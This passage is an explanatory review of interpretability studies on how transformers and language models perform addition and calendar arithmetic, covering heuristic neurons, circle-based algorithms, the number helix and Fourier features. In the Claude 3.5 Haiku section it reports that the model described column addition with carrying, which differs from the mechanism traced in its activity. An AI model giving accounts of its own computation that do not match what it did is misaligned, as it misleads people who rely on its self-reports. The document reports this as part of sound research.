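Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modular Arithmetic* that the rule neurons are parts of a procedure that computes each digit of the answer separately. For each digit position, they selected neurons whose activity distinguishes the digit sums at that position, such as 7 + 1 in the units of 347 + 231. Then, while the model solved 347 + 231, they replaced the activity of the units neurons with the activity those neurons had on 261 + 512. If the model computes each digit separately, it should answer 573, which combines the first two digits of 578, its original answer, with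 the last digit of 773, the answer to 261 + 512.

In Llama3-8B, such swaps changed the answer to exactly the predicted number in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The neurons' rules also tended to match their group's digit position. For example, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one for even results belonged to the units group. Baeumel and colleagues present this comparison of rules and positions as a small, exploratory analysis. On average, 60.3% of the MLP neurons in a layer belong to one of their groups, so the swaps replace far more of the model than the 200 neurons per layer in the bag of heuristics.

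The digit procedure also falls short of column addition. The main experiments avoided carrying. When the researchers introduced a carry by moving the units activity from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231, the probability of 572, the answer without the carry, rose much more than that of 582, the answer with it. Some other part of the model therefore probably handles carrying.

Evidence from a much smaller model suggests that it does arithmetic by simple rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) probed a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on arithmetic. At the position where the model gives its answer, the probes could read the last digit of each operand but found hardly any trace of the last digit of the sum, which a procedure for adding the units should produce. This finding may apply less to Llama3-8B, where the answer is easy to read in late layers.

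Nikankin and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that put several digits into one token. Column addition requires separate digits, and a model with single-digit tokens has a different task. For 347 + 231, it first has to produce only the 5 and can produce the other digits in later predictions. In one such model, Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues found a large hundreds group that lasts to the final layer, a tens group that shrinks sharply after layer 31, and no units group. They suggest that the tens group checks for a carry.

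The evidence that the rule neurons are a major mechanism is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model doesn't use an algorithm, since the neurons could matter this much either as independent rules or as parts of an organised computation.

### The same neurons in symbols, text and code

Nikankin and colleagues used bare calculations, but a model may do much better or worse when the same calculation is written in another form. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of multiplications written as bare calculations, 96.9% as Python code and 65.3% as word problems. The July 2026 study tested whether Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models use different neurons for these formats.

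The researchers ranked neurons separately for each format and compared the rankings. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that lower-ranked neurons are more specific to one format. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer and setting the other late MLP neurons to their means preserved nearly full performance. Removing the shared neurons quickly degraded performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

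One experiment used calculations that the model solved in one format but failed in another. The researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. In division, it corrected about 90% when the activity came from word problems, but the results varied more when it came from code. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

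The study concludes that failures come from different activity in a circuit the formats share, not from separate circuits. The transfer is good evidence that later layers use the shared neurons in the same way in each format, but it is weaker evidence about what causes a failure. The successful run had already computed the answer, so copying its late neurons may just have copied the answer. The fault could lie earlier, for example in the attention heads that deliver the operands. The study did not test those heads across formats, and it cites earlier work in which an attention route sufficient for direct arithmetic failed on word problems and code.

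The rule labels transferred between formats less well than the neurons did. In Llama-3-8B, 594 of the 784 shared addition neurons received a label, as did 424 of the 768 for division. Averaged over the four operations, 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same families of rules in all three formats, compared with a few per cent expected by chance. This criterion is strict because a neuron can belong to several families. On a more lenient measure, the families overlapped by 75% between pairs of formats.

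The agreement was highest for addition, at 53.9%, and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. A neuron that implements the rule "the result is between 150 and 180" should do so whether the problem is in Python or in English. Either the labels describe the neurons only loosely, or the neurons behave somewhat differently in each format.

### Models that reason at length

Nikankin and colleagues found no arithmetic algorithm, so they suggested that improving models' mathematical ability may require fundamental changes to training and architectures. They doubted that adjustments after training, such as activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activity as it runs, would be enough. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of intermediate steps. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-rithmetic* that language models have won medals at international mathematics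 competitions and contributed to research, yet still make mistakes when adding long numbers.

In one experiment, researchers asked several models to add two numbers of equal length and write only the answer, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually ran a short program to do the sum. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

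Many of the errors look like slips in column addition. In some, the model had shifted one number sideways before adding. In others, it had carried from a column that summed to 9 or failed to carry from one that summed to 10. These two kinds made up 62.9% of GPT-5's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying mistakes were largely independent of one another. If each column summing to 9 or 10 had a 1% chance of going wrong, a problem with 20 such columns would come out right about 82% of the time.

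These errors could reflect either an algorithm carried out imperfectly or rules based on approximate size, which would fail in borderline cases because a rough estimate cannot distinguish a column that just reaches 10 from one that just misses it. Bie and colleagues point out that the bag of heuristics concerns answers computed in a single forward pass, which is one run through the layers and produces one token. A model needs many passes to produce a hundred-digit sum, even without written reasoning.

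Success at long reasoning is no easier to interpret. The medals are partly consistent with the suggestion that new training would improve models' mathematics, but the models may still make each individual prediction the same way as before.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) offers some evidence of how models use the steps they write. Each test problem included an equation for an intermediate value, *b*, and the model wrote this value in its chain of reasoning. Before the chain began, the researchers replaced the model's activity from layer 12 onwards with its activity on another problem, either at the end of the equation or at the last token of the prompt. In 40 pairs of problems, this never changed the value the model then wrote for *b*. The model restated the equation and calculated *b* from the restated text. The chain shows which calculation the model performed at that point, but not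 whether it used simple rules or an algorithm to get the number.

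## Arithmetic by rotation on circles

Nikankin and colleagues found their rules in models that learned arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. In much smaller transformers trained only to add, researchers have found an algorithm that adds numbers by rotating points on circles and accounts for nearly all of the output. This algorithm inspired the later claim that language models add with trigonometry.

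### A network that adds on circles

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as a clock does at 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 and wrap round at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network had four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems and tested it on the rest.

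In the trained network, the vector for a number *a* contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The attention heads and the MLP combine the coordinates of the two operands according to standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

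sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of the point at angle w(a + b), so the network has added the two angles. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. The output weights then compare that point with the position of every candidate answer *c*. The logit of *c* is approximately a weighted sum, over several values of k, of

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

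If the network used only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high is about 3 degrees from the correct answer on the circle, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five cosines are added with equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

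Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing the five key frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance, while removing all other frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency did not change accuracy. The Clock therefore passes both tests for a major mechanism, since the network works with little else and fails without it.

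### How the Clock emerges in training

In its first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training problems rather than using this algorithm, and it still did badly on unseen problems. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two versions of the loss, which measures how little probability a network gives to the correct answers. For the first, they kept only the five key frequencies in the logits. For the second, they removed those frequencies and used only the training problems. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses on training and unseen problems stayed flat, but the loss with only the key frequencies fell and the loss without them rose. The network was gradually switching from memorised answers to the Clock, even on problems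 it had already got right.

Performance on unseen problems improved abruptly in the next 4,600 passes, when the memorised solution disappeared. For thousands of passes before that, the network already contained a working part of a general algorithm. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it, probably because leftovers from memorisation interfered on new problems.

The switch depends on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights. The Clock can solve the training problems with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the network never grokked. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. This account correctly predicted that a network could lose its general solution ("ungrokking") or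 acquire only a partial one ("semi-grokking").

The network was trained under unusual conditions, with only one task and the same few thousand problems repeated thousands of times. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that one mechanism similarly replaced another in Pythia-6.9B during the part of training they examined.

### The Pizza algorithm

A network can represent numbers on circles without using the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round at 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed to give every position the same weight. Both learned the task and arranged the numbers on circles, but the second used a different algorithm.

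The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The second network started by averaging the two points, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The average of the two numbers' positions lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre that depends only on their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 3, 1 and 4, and 11 and 6 all add up to 5 after wrapping round. The averages of the first two pairs lie in the direction of half past two, and the average of the third lies on the opposite side, towards half past eight. The averages for one answer fill two opposite slices of the disc, so the researchers called this the Pizza algorithm.

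The network then has to double the angle, because the average points along half of w(a + b). It can do so with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and simple neurons can compute absolute values easily. The resulting logit for a candidate *c* is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, which is absent from the Clock, makes the Pizza less reliable when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because the average of their points is close to the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the points for 1 and 7 average to the centre, as do those for 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

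This factor lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the second network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its logits. The Clock formula, which the network was not using, still explained about 75%. A formula built from the right waves can therefore fit a network well and still be wrong about how it computes the answer.

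The same network also contained a minor mechanism. Its three main circles gave 99.7% accuracy on their own, although each had weak spots. Three further circles could have covered these weak spots, because they placed numbers that were opposite each other on the main circles close together. These extra circles were plainly visible in the number vectors but gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suspect that they formed early in training to help the main circles, then lost most of their influence through weight decay.

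Whether a network used the Clock or the Pizza depended on its architecture. Stronger attention made the Clock more likely, wider layers made the Pizza more likely, and some networks may have combined the two. Many networks used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers arranged numbers on circles. Some of the others placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Even for a task this simple, finding the Clock in one network is weak evidence that another network uses it.

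A periodic circuit can also do all of the adding in a network that does other tasks too. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that assign numbers to letters and then give a sum to complete, such as b = 17 followed by b + 19, with addition modulo 59. Attention finds the assigned numbers and sends them to the last MLP, which adds them. When the researchers ran the adding part separately on every pair of numbers, it was 99.94% accurate. Its neurons' inputs closely matched the sum of two waves, one in each operand. The circuit received almost the same input whether a problem used letters or plain numbers. Exoo and colleagues analysed one training run in detail but expect others to give similar results.

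### Adding 36 and 59 with decimal circles

Circles can help with ordinary addition, even though it does not wrap around, if their periods suit decimal digits. On a circle with period 10, adding 1 is a rotation of 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit share a position. On a circle with period 100, adding 1 is a rotation of 3.6 degrees, and the position gives the last two digits.

To add 36 and 59 on the period-10 circle, a model adds 216 and 324 degrees. The total of 540 degrees is one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5. On the period-100 circle, it adds 129.6 and 212.4 degrees to get 342 degrees, the position of 95. It does not have to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because the period-100 circle represents both digits together.

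The period-100 circle alone gives 95, but 94 is only 3.6 degrees away on it, so a little noise could change the answer. The smaller circles reduce this risk. The following table shows the Clock's scores for several candidates c, each calculated by summing cos(2π(95 − c)/T) over circles with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The scores weight all four circles equally, which a real model may not do.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
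|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The small circles nearly rule out 94, but they can't distinguish 95 from 85, which has the same last digit. An answer that is off by 10 is therefore much harder to rule out than one that is off by 1. None of the circles can distinguish 95 from 195, because all four periods divide 100. To tell those two apart, a model needs some information about size that does not repeat.

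### The number helix

In February 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported decimal circles of this kind in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They first analysed how GPT-J's activity after its first layer varies across the numbers up to 360, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because the wave was large and partly because it suits base 10. The choice of periods was not entirely clear, because the wave with period 2 disappeared when they included one more number in the analysis.

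The activity also had a component that rose roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. The researchers combined the line and the circles in one formula:

helix(a) = C × [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

The matrix C, fitted to the model's activity, turns the nine values in square brackets into a residual-stream vector. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also use the word for a line combined with all four circles.

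They tested the formula by patching. For 36 + 59, for example, they would run the model on 21 + 59, replace the activity at "21" with the formula's vector for 36, and measure how much the logit of 95 rose. The table gives the average rise in GPT-J over 100 pairs of problems, at the best layer for each replacement.

| Replacement for the first number's activity | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
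|---|---|
| Actual activity from the other problem | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Largest principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix had 86% of the effect of the real activity. It did better than the principal components, the directions in which activity varies most, although those could capture any pattern. Most of its effect came from the circles, since the line added only 0.38. The result held when the researchers fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. When they fitted it to numbers in shuffled order, it had no relevant effect. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing all of the activity at that position.

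This is strong evidence that GPT-J takes the operands from these directions when it adds. It doesn't show how the model adds them, because any method, including a collection of simple rules, needs to receive the operands. The helix was also less successful outside addition and subtraction. For whole-number division by 5, it scored 4.55, the same as the polynomial, while the principal components scored 5.24, so the model's number vectors probably contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

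### From two helices to an answer in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers in four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at that operand's position.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 use them to build the helix of the sum.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 turn the helix of the sum into logits.

A few attention heads also help with the last two steps. The main evidence for the third step is that the helix of the sum closely matches the activity at the last position. At some layers, the helix's nine values preserved more of the effect on the answer than 27 principal components did.

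The circuit uses few attention heads. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them. The researchers classified 11 of the 20 as heads that move the operands, 5 as heads that write the sum to the output, and 4 as mixed. They then replaced each head's output with the helices that its class should carry, and allowed heads in the first two classes to act only through their expected routes. This preserved almost 80% of the effect of the 20 heads' actual outputs.

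The MLPs have more influence. Patching eleven of the 28 produced 95% of the effect of patching all of them. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix of the sum matched their output increasingly well, and they affected the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the match worsened and the MLPs acted more directly on the logits. This is what we would expect if the earlier group builds the sum and the later group converts it into an answer.

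The researchers then examined individual neurons. GPT-J still solved 80% of the prompts with only 4,587 neurons active, about 1% of the total, and all others held at their averages. The researchers modeled the input to each of these neurons as a combination of straight lines and waves in *a*, *b* and *a + b*, using the four helix periods for the waves. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of the performance. If both figures refer to the same neurons, the fitted version solved about 60% of the prompts.

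This test is demanding because errors in thousands of approximations can add up. But the formula is flexible, with 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, and it approximates only the neuron's input. The test still uses the neuron's real response and output vector. A neuron that applies a simple rule, such as "the result is even", would also fit the formula.

GPT-J's mistakes offer some independent support. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Decimal circles should make these answers score close to the correct one. A failure to carry does not seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because problems that require a carry were no more common among them. The researchers concluded that the error probably arises when the model converts the helix of the sum into logits. A general preference for smaller numbers may explain why low answers are more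 common than high ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model with a number line also uses circles because circles tolerate noise better. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors that looked almost perfect, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding positions along it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

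### The missing multiplication

The main step in the Clock algorithm is multiplying sines and cosines from the two operands. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find where GPT-J does this. They showed that a group of MLPs takes in the operand helices and outputs the helix of the sum, and they suggest that the MLPs do this using trigonometric identities. But the Pizza algorithm also turns points on circles into a point for the sum, without multiplying them, and a large set of rules might do the same. There is good evidence that the inputs and an intermediate result are circular, but weaker evidence that the model uses rotation to get from one to the other.

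In Llama3.1-8B, helices describe the operands well, but the helix of the sum had less effect on the answers than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because its MLPs are designed differently, with each neuron multiplying two separate readings of the residual stream. Addition may also work differently for operands of 100 or more, because GPT-J's number vectors change abruptly at 100.

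### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, released in May 2026, examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents the months as 12 positions on a circle, and represents weekdays and hours on similar circles. It might therefore answer the question by moving six places around the circle of months, from August to February.

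The model represents the months as a circle, but it does not seem to add by rotating around it. It answered every question correctly when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% when the count had to continue past December. On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other, so these errors count against rotation. The researchers also found the circle of months at the word "August", but not at the last position in layer 18, where the model combines the two inputs. A circle for the answer appeared at that position only in layers 22 to 25.

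To find the month six months after August, the model appears to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. The swaps between prompts that suggested an intermediate sum also work from ordinary addition to calendar and clock questions. For example, moving the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer "February". These swaps produced the predicted month, weekday or hour at least 40% of the time, and for months they came close to the model's normal accuracy. Swaps from months to addition gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never made the name of a month more probable.

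Circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 would allow the mistake of an extra 100, because all of these periods divide 100. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't need to represent hundreds when it works with months.

The intermediate sum also helps locate some of the model's errors. When the model answered a question about months wrongly, the swaps still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert a number such as 30 into a month.

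Weekdays fit this account less well. The model's sums came out as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, while another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers have no good explanation and describe these results as messy.

### Steering the sum

The researchers also trained probes on ordinary addition to find the decimal circles in layer 18, and used them to change the answers to calendar questions. For "what is four months after March?", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. Turning every circle to the angle for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all prompts, the probability moved to the intended answers.

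However, the researchers had to place the new points at ten times their normal distance from the centre. Even then, the results varied by prompt. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" and mostly failed for "three months after January". *Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that these features alone may not fully override the later computation.

A push this large shows that later layers respond to the circles, but not how much the circles contribute at normal strength. The swaps within ordinary addition nearly always succeeded, and they used activity from real prompts without enlarging it. The swapped part of the residual stream overlaps with the circles but is not identical to them. One possible explanation is that the model also represents the sum in ways the circles do not capture. Another is that the probes found directions that predict the sum well but only partly match the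 ones later layers use.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that compute the sum, the researchers searched the layer-18 MLP for those whose output vectors lie largely within the part of the stream that holds the sum. They chose the cut-off by eye and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The table gives the model's accuracy with these neurons set to zero, and with all the others in the layer set to zero instead.

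| Task | Intact model | The 28 set to zero | Others in layer 18 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The 28 neurons play a major role in addition, since the model loses about three quarters of its correct answers without them. It still solves 24% of the problems, more than the 0.5% expected by chance, so other parts of the model can produce some correct answers.

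For the results in the last column, all attention heads and every other MLP stayed active, so the 28 neurons did not add the numbers on their own. The results show that the model needs little else from layer 18's MLP. Calculating the 28 neurons' share of that MLP's contribution would also require the model's accuracy with the whole MLP set to zero. Most of the extra addition errors involved large numbers, which suggests that the cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods.

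The neurons form groups, each with its own period. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with period 5 write vectors that together point towards 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The neurons with period 10 also point towards 2, the last digit. One of the two neurons with period 2 responds when both numbers are even, and the other when one is even and one is odd. Setting only these two neurons to zero moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, much as 94 would become more likely relative to 95 without the period-2 circle.

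These neurons may also perform part of the missing multiplication. Each multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 have one reading that depends mainly on the starting time and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. The researchers think this helps the model combine the two inputs, and the Clock requires this kind of product. But in ordinary addition, the task for which the Clock was proposed, both readings in all 28 neurons depend on both operands, so the separate products are hard to identify.

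## Rough size and exact digits computed side by side

Since 95 and 195 have the same position on decimal circles, a model that uses them also needs an estimate of the answer's size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that one model computes the rough size and the exact digits separately and combines them in its logits. Their study came out in June 2024, before the work on the bag of heuristics and the number helix.

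### Adding 15 and 93 with waves

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on addition problems such as "Put together 15 and 93." Neither number exceeded 260, so every sum was a single token. The fine-tuned model solved 99.74% of problems it had not seen.

They first applied the logit lens after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-ranked number was rarely correct but was often within 10 of the answer. The model seemed to approximate the sum and then refine it, whereas a memorised answer would more likely appear all at once.

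They then applied the lens to each attention block and MLP separately. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of all even numbers, and most MLPs favoured numbers near 108. To separate such patterns, the researchers used a Fourier transform, which rewrites the logits of the numbers from 0 to 520 as a sum of waves. Wave number k has a period of 520/k. They counted waves with k of 50 or more, and so a period of 10.4 or less, as high-frequency. Of these, the waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out across the whole test set.

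Like the decimal circles, the waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 together single out numbers with the right last digit, here 8. A wave with period 520 that peaks at 108 loses less than 1% of its height between 108 and 118, and less than 0.01% between 108 and 109, so it can indicate little more than the rough size of the answer. When Zhou and colleagues added up just the five strongest waves in the final logits for this problem, the sum peaked at 108.

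### Filtering out one kind of wave

To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, the researchers filtered one kind out of the attention blocks, the MLPs or both. The filter replaces each output vector with the closest vector that adds no wave of that kind to the logits. The table gives the model's accuracy after each filtering.

| Filter applied to | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
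|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Without the MLPs' low frequencies, the model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the high frequencies from attention, it missed by less than 6. These errors fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the sum and attention mainly determines its remainders.

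Removing the low frequencies everywhere lowers accuracy by 93.8 percentage points, and removing the high frequencies lowers it by 72.7. These losses add up to far more than the 99.74 points the model could lose, because most correct answers need both parts and are therefore counted in both losses. Both parts are therefore major on this test set, but the losses are not shares of a whole. Comparing the correct answer with a particular wrong answer is more informative. The low frequencies are mostly responsible for ruling out 118, and the high frequencies are mostly responsible for ruling out 109.

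The rows for a single type of block are easy to misread, because each type can partly compensate for the other. Removing only the MLPs' high frequencies lowers accuracy by 1.6 points, which Zhou and colleagues describe as no impact. But once attention's high frequencies are gone, removing the MLPs' lowers it by another 51.3 points. Similarly, removing attention's low frequencies lowers accuracy by 0.6 points if the MLPs' low frequencies are intact and by 30 points if they are already gone.

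Shapley values, which average over the two orders of removal, attribute 64% of the loss from removing the high frequencies to attention and 84% of the loss from removing the low ones to the MLPs. Attention and the MLPs do specialise, but less than the single filters suggest. The filter also removes only what a block would write directly into the number logits, so it leaves information about the operands in other directions intact.

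### What pre-training contributes

Zhou and colleagues also trained the same network on addition alone, starting from random weights. It reached 94.44% accuracy and showed no periodic features. Many of its mistakes were off by one, as we would expect from a model that only estimates size.

The fine-tuned model's accuracy falls to 27% without its high-frequency waves, but a network that never had them solves 94% of the problems. The fine-tuned model depends on exact remainders because of how it learned to add, though the task can mostly be done without them.

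The periodic features seem to come from the number vectors that a model learns in pre-training. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained on addition from random weights. With pre-trained number vectors held fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Other models show a similar pattern without fine-tuning. With four solved examples in the prompt, multiples of 10 made up 93% of GPT-J's errors, 73% of those of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, and 100% of those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers also found the waves in GPT-J and Phi-2. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are closed models, they had only the errors as evidence, and other mechanisms could produce the same errors.

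### Claude 3.5 Haiku on 36 + 59

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku also splits addition into an approximate and an exact part. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how it completes "calc: 36+59=". They described the model's activity in terms of features, patterns picked out by a separately trained network that often have a recognisable meaning. They then graphed how these features raise or lower one another, though such graphs leave part of the activity untraced.

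One path in the graph works with approximate sizes. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding about 36 to about 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. The other path works with last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. The researchers compare the feature for the pair of endings to a lookup table, because the model appears to have memorised the sums of single digits.

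The last digit alone leaves 85, 95 and 105 among the candidates, and the estimate of 92 is wrong. Together they give 95, because it is the candidate closest to 92, at a distance of 3 compared with 7 for 85. This works whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. As with the period-100 circle, the model doesn't need a separate carry.

The researchers also tested the lookup step in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, a list of references where the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer was 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for 6 + 9 was active. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Suppressing the 6 + 9 feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect through later features was strong enough to change the prediction. A measure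 of direct contributions would have ranked this feature as minor.

Such a measure can even count a necessary step as harmful. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards the wrong answer, 9, but later features depend on that 9 to reach 27.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit features as the graph for the sum alone. The model probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add because training favored correct sums. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of which mechanism is major.

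The graphs trace individual prompts, so they don't measure either path's contribution in a way that could be compared with the accuracy figures for GPT-2-XL. But they suggest the same relationship, in which each path rules out wrong answers that the other does not.

### One circle for each digit

An answer that is off by 10 or 100 usually has one wrong digit, so such errors could also come from a model that represents each digit separately and has no overall estimate of size. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this possibility in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

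When Llama added seven numbers in 5,000 problems, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. The model also compared pairs of numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If it relied on size, it should have struggled most with close pairs such as 121 and 122.

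Levy and Geva then trained one probe per digit, which maps the model's activity to a point on a circle with ten positions. On numbers held out from training, the probes recovered every digit 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy was 67% and 72% with digits in base 5, and at most 16% in the other small bases they tried. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Mistral gives each digit its own token and Llama does not, so the way a model splits up numbers doesn't explain the result.

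To test whether Llama uses these circles, researchers moved a digit's point to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit and drop any carry. In "375 + 0 =", flipping the tens digit should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable edit to a straight-line representation succeeded less than 1% of the time.

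The circles therefore affect the output, but exact hits are rare, so it is unclear how much of the number they carry. Levy and Geva say that the model may hold several redundant representations, or that some information may leave the number's position before layer 3, where they intervened. The task was also to add 0, which tests only whether the model reads a number from its digits. The flip can't distinguish a circle for the tens digit from the period-100 circle of the helix, because half a turn on the period-100 circle adds 50, which also changes 375 to 325 if the hundreds digit stays fixed.

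*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) describes the order in which such information becomes readable in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. All the probes are applied at the last position of the prompt.

| Information | Layers at which it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Form of the expression, such as a + b or a + a | Near-perfect by layer 14 for four-digit numbers |
| Carries in the units, tens and hundreds | Rising from layer 14, near-perfect by 19 |
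| The sum, within a range of ten numbers | Rising sharply at layer 16, near-perfect by 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High and stable after layer 28 |
| Correct answer ranked first by the logit lens | Between layers 23 and 31 |

Yan interprets this as a sequence from structure to calculation to digits to output, and as evidence against memorisation. The order is less clear than it looks in the table. The sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, and the probes could tell them apart by layer 19. Separate digits may show up in later layers only because reading a digit across all sums is harder for a probe.

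Finding a carry in the model's activations is also weak evidence that the model adds by carrying. For example, the hundreds column overflows exactly when the sum exceeds 999, so a good estimate of the sum's size could provide the same information. The account relies on probes and the logit lens, so it doesn't show which stages affect the answer most.

### A carry procedure in small models

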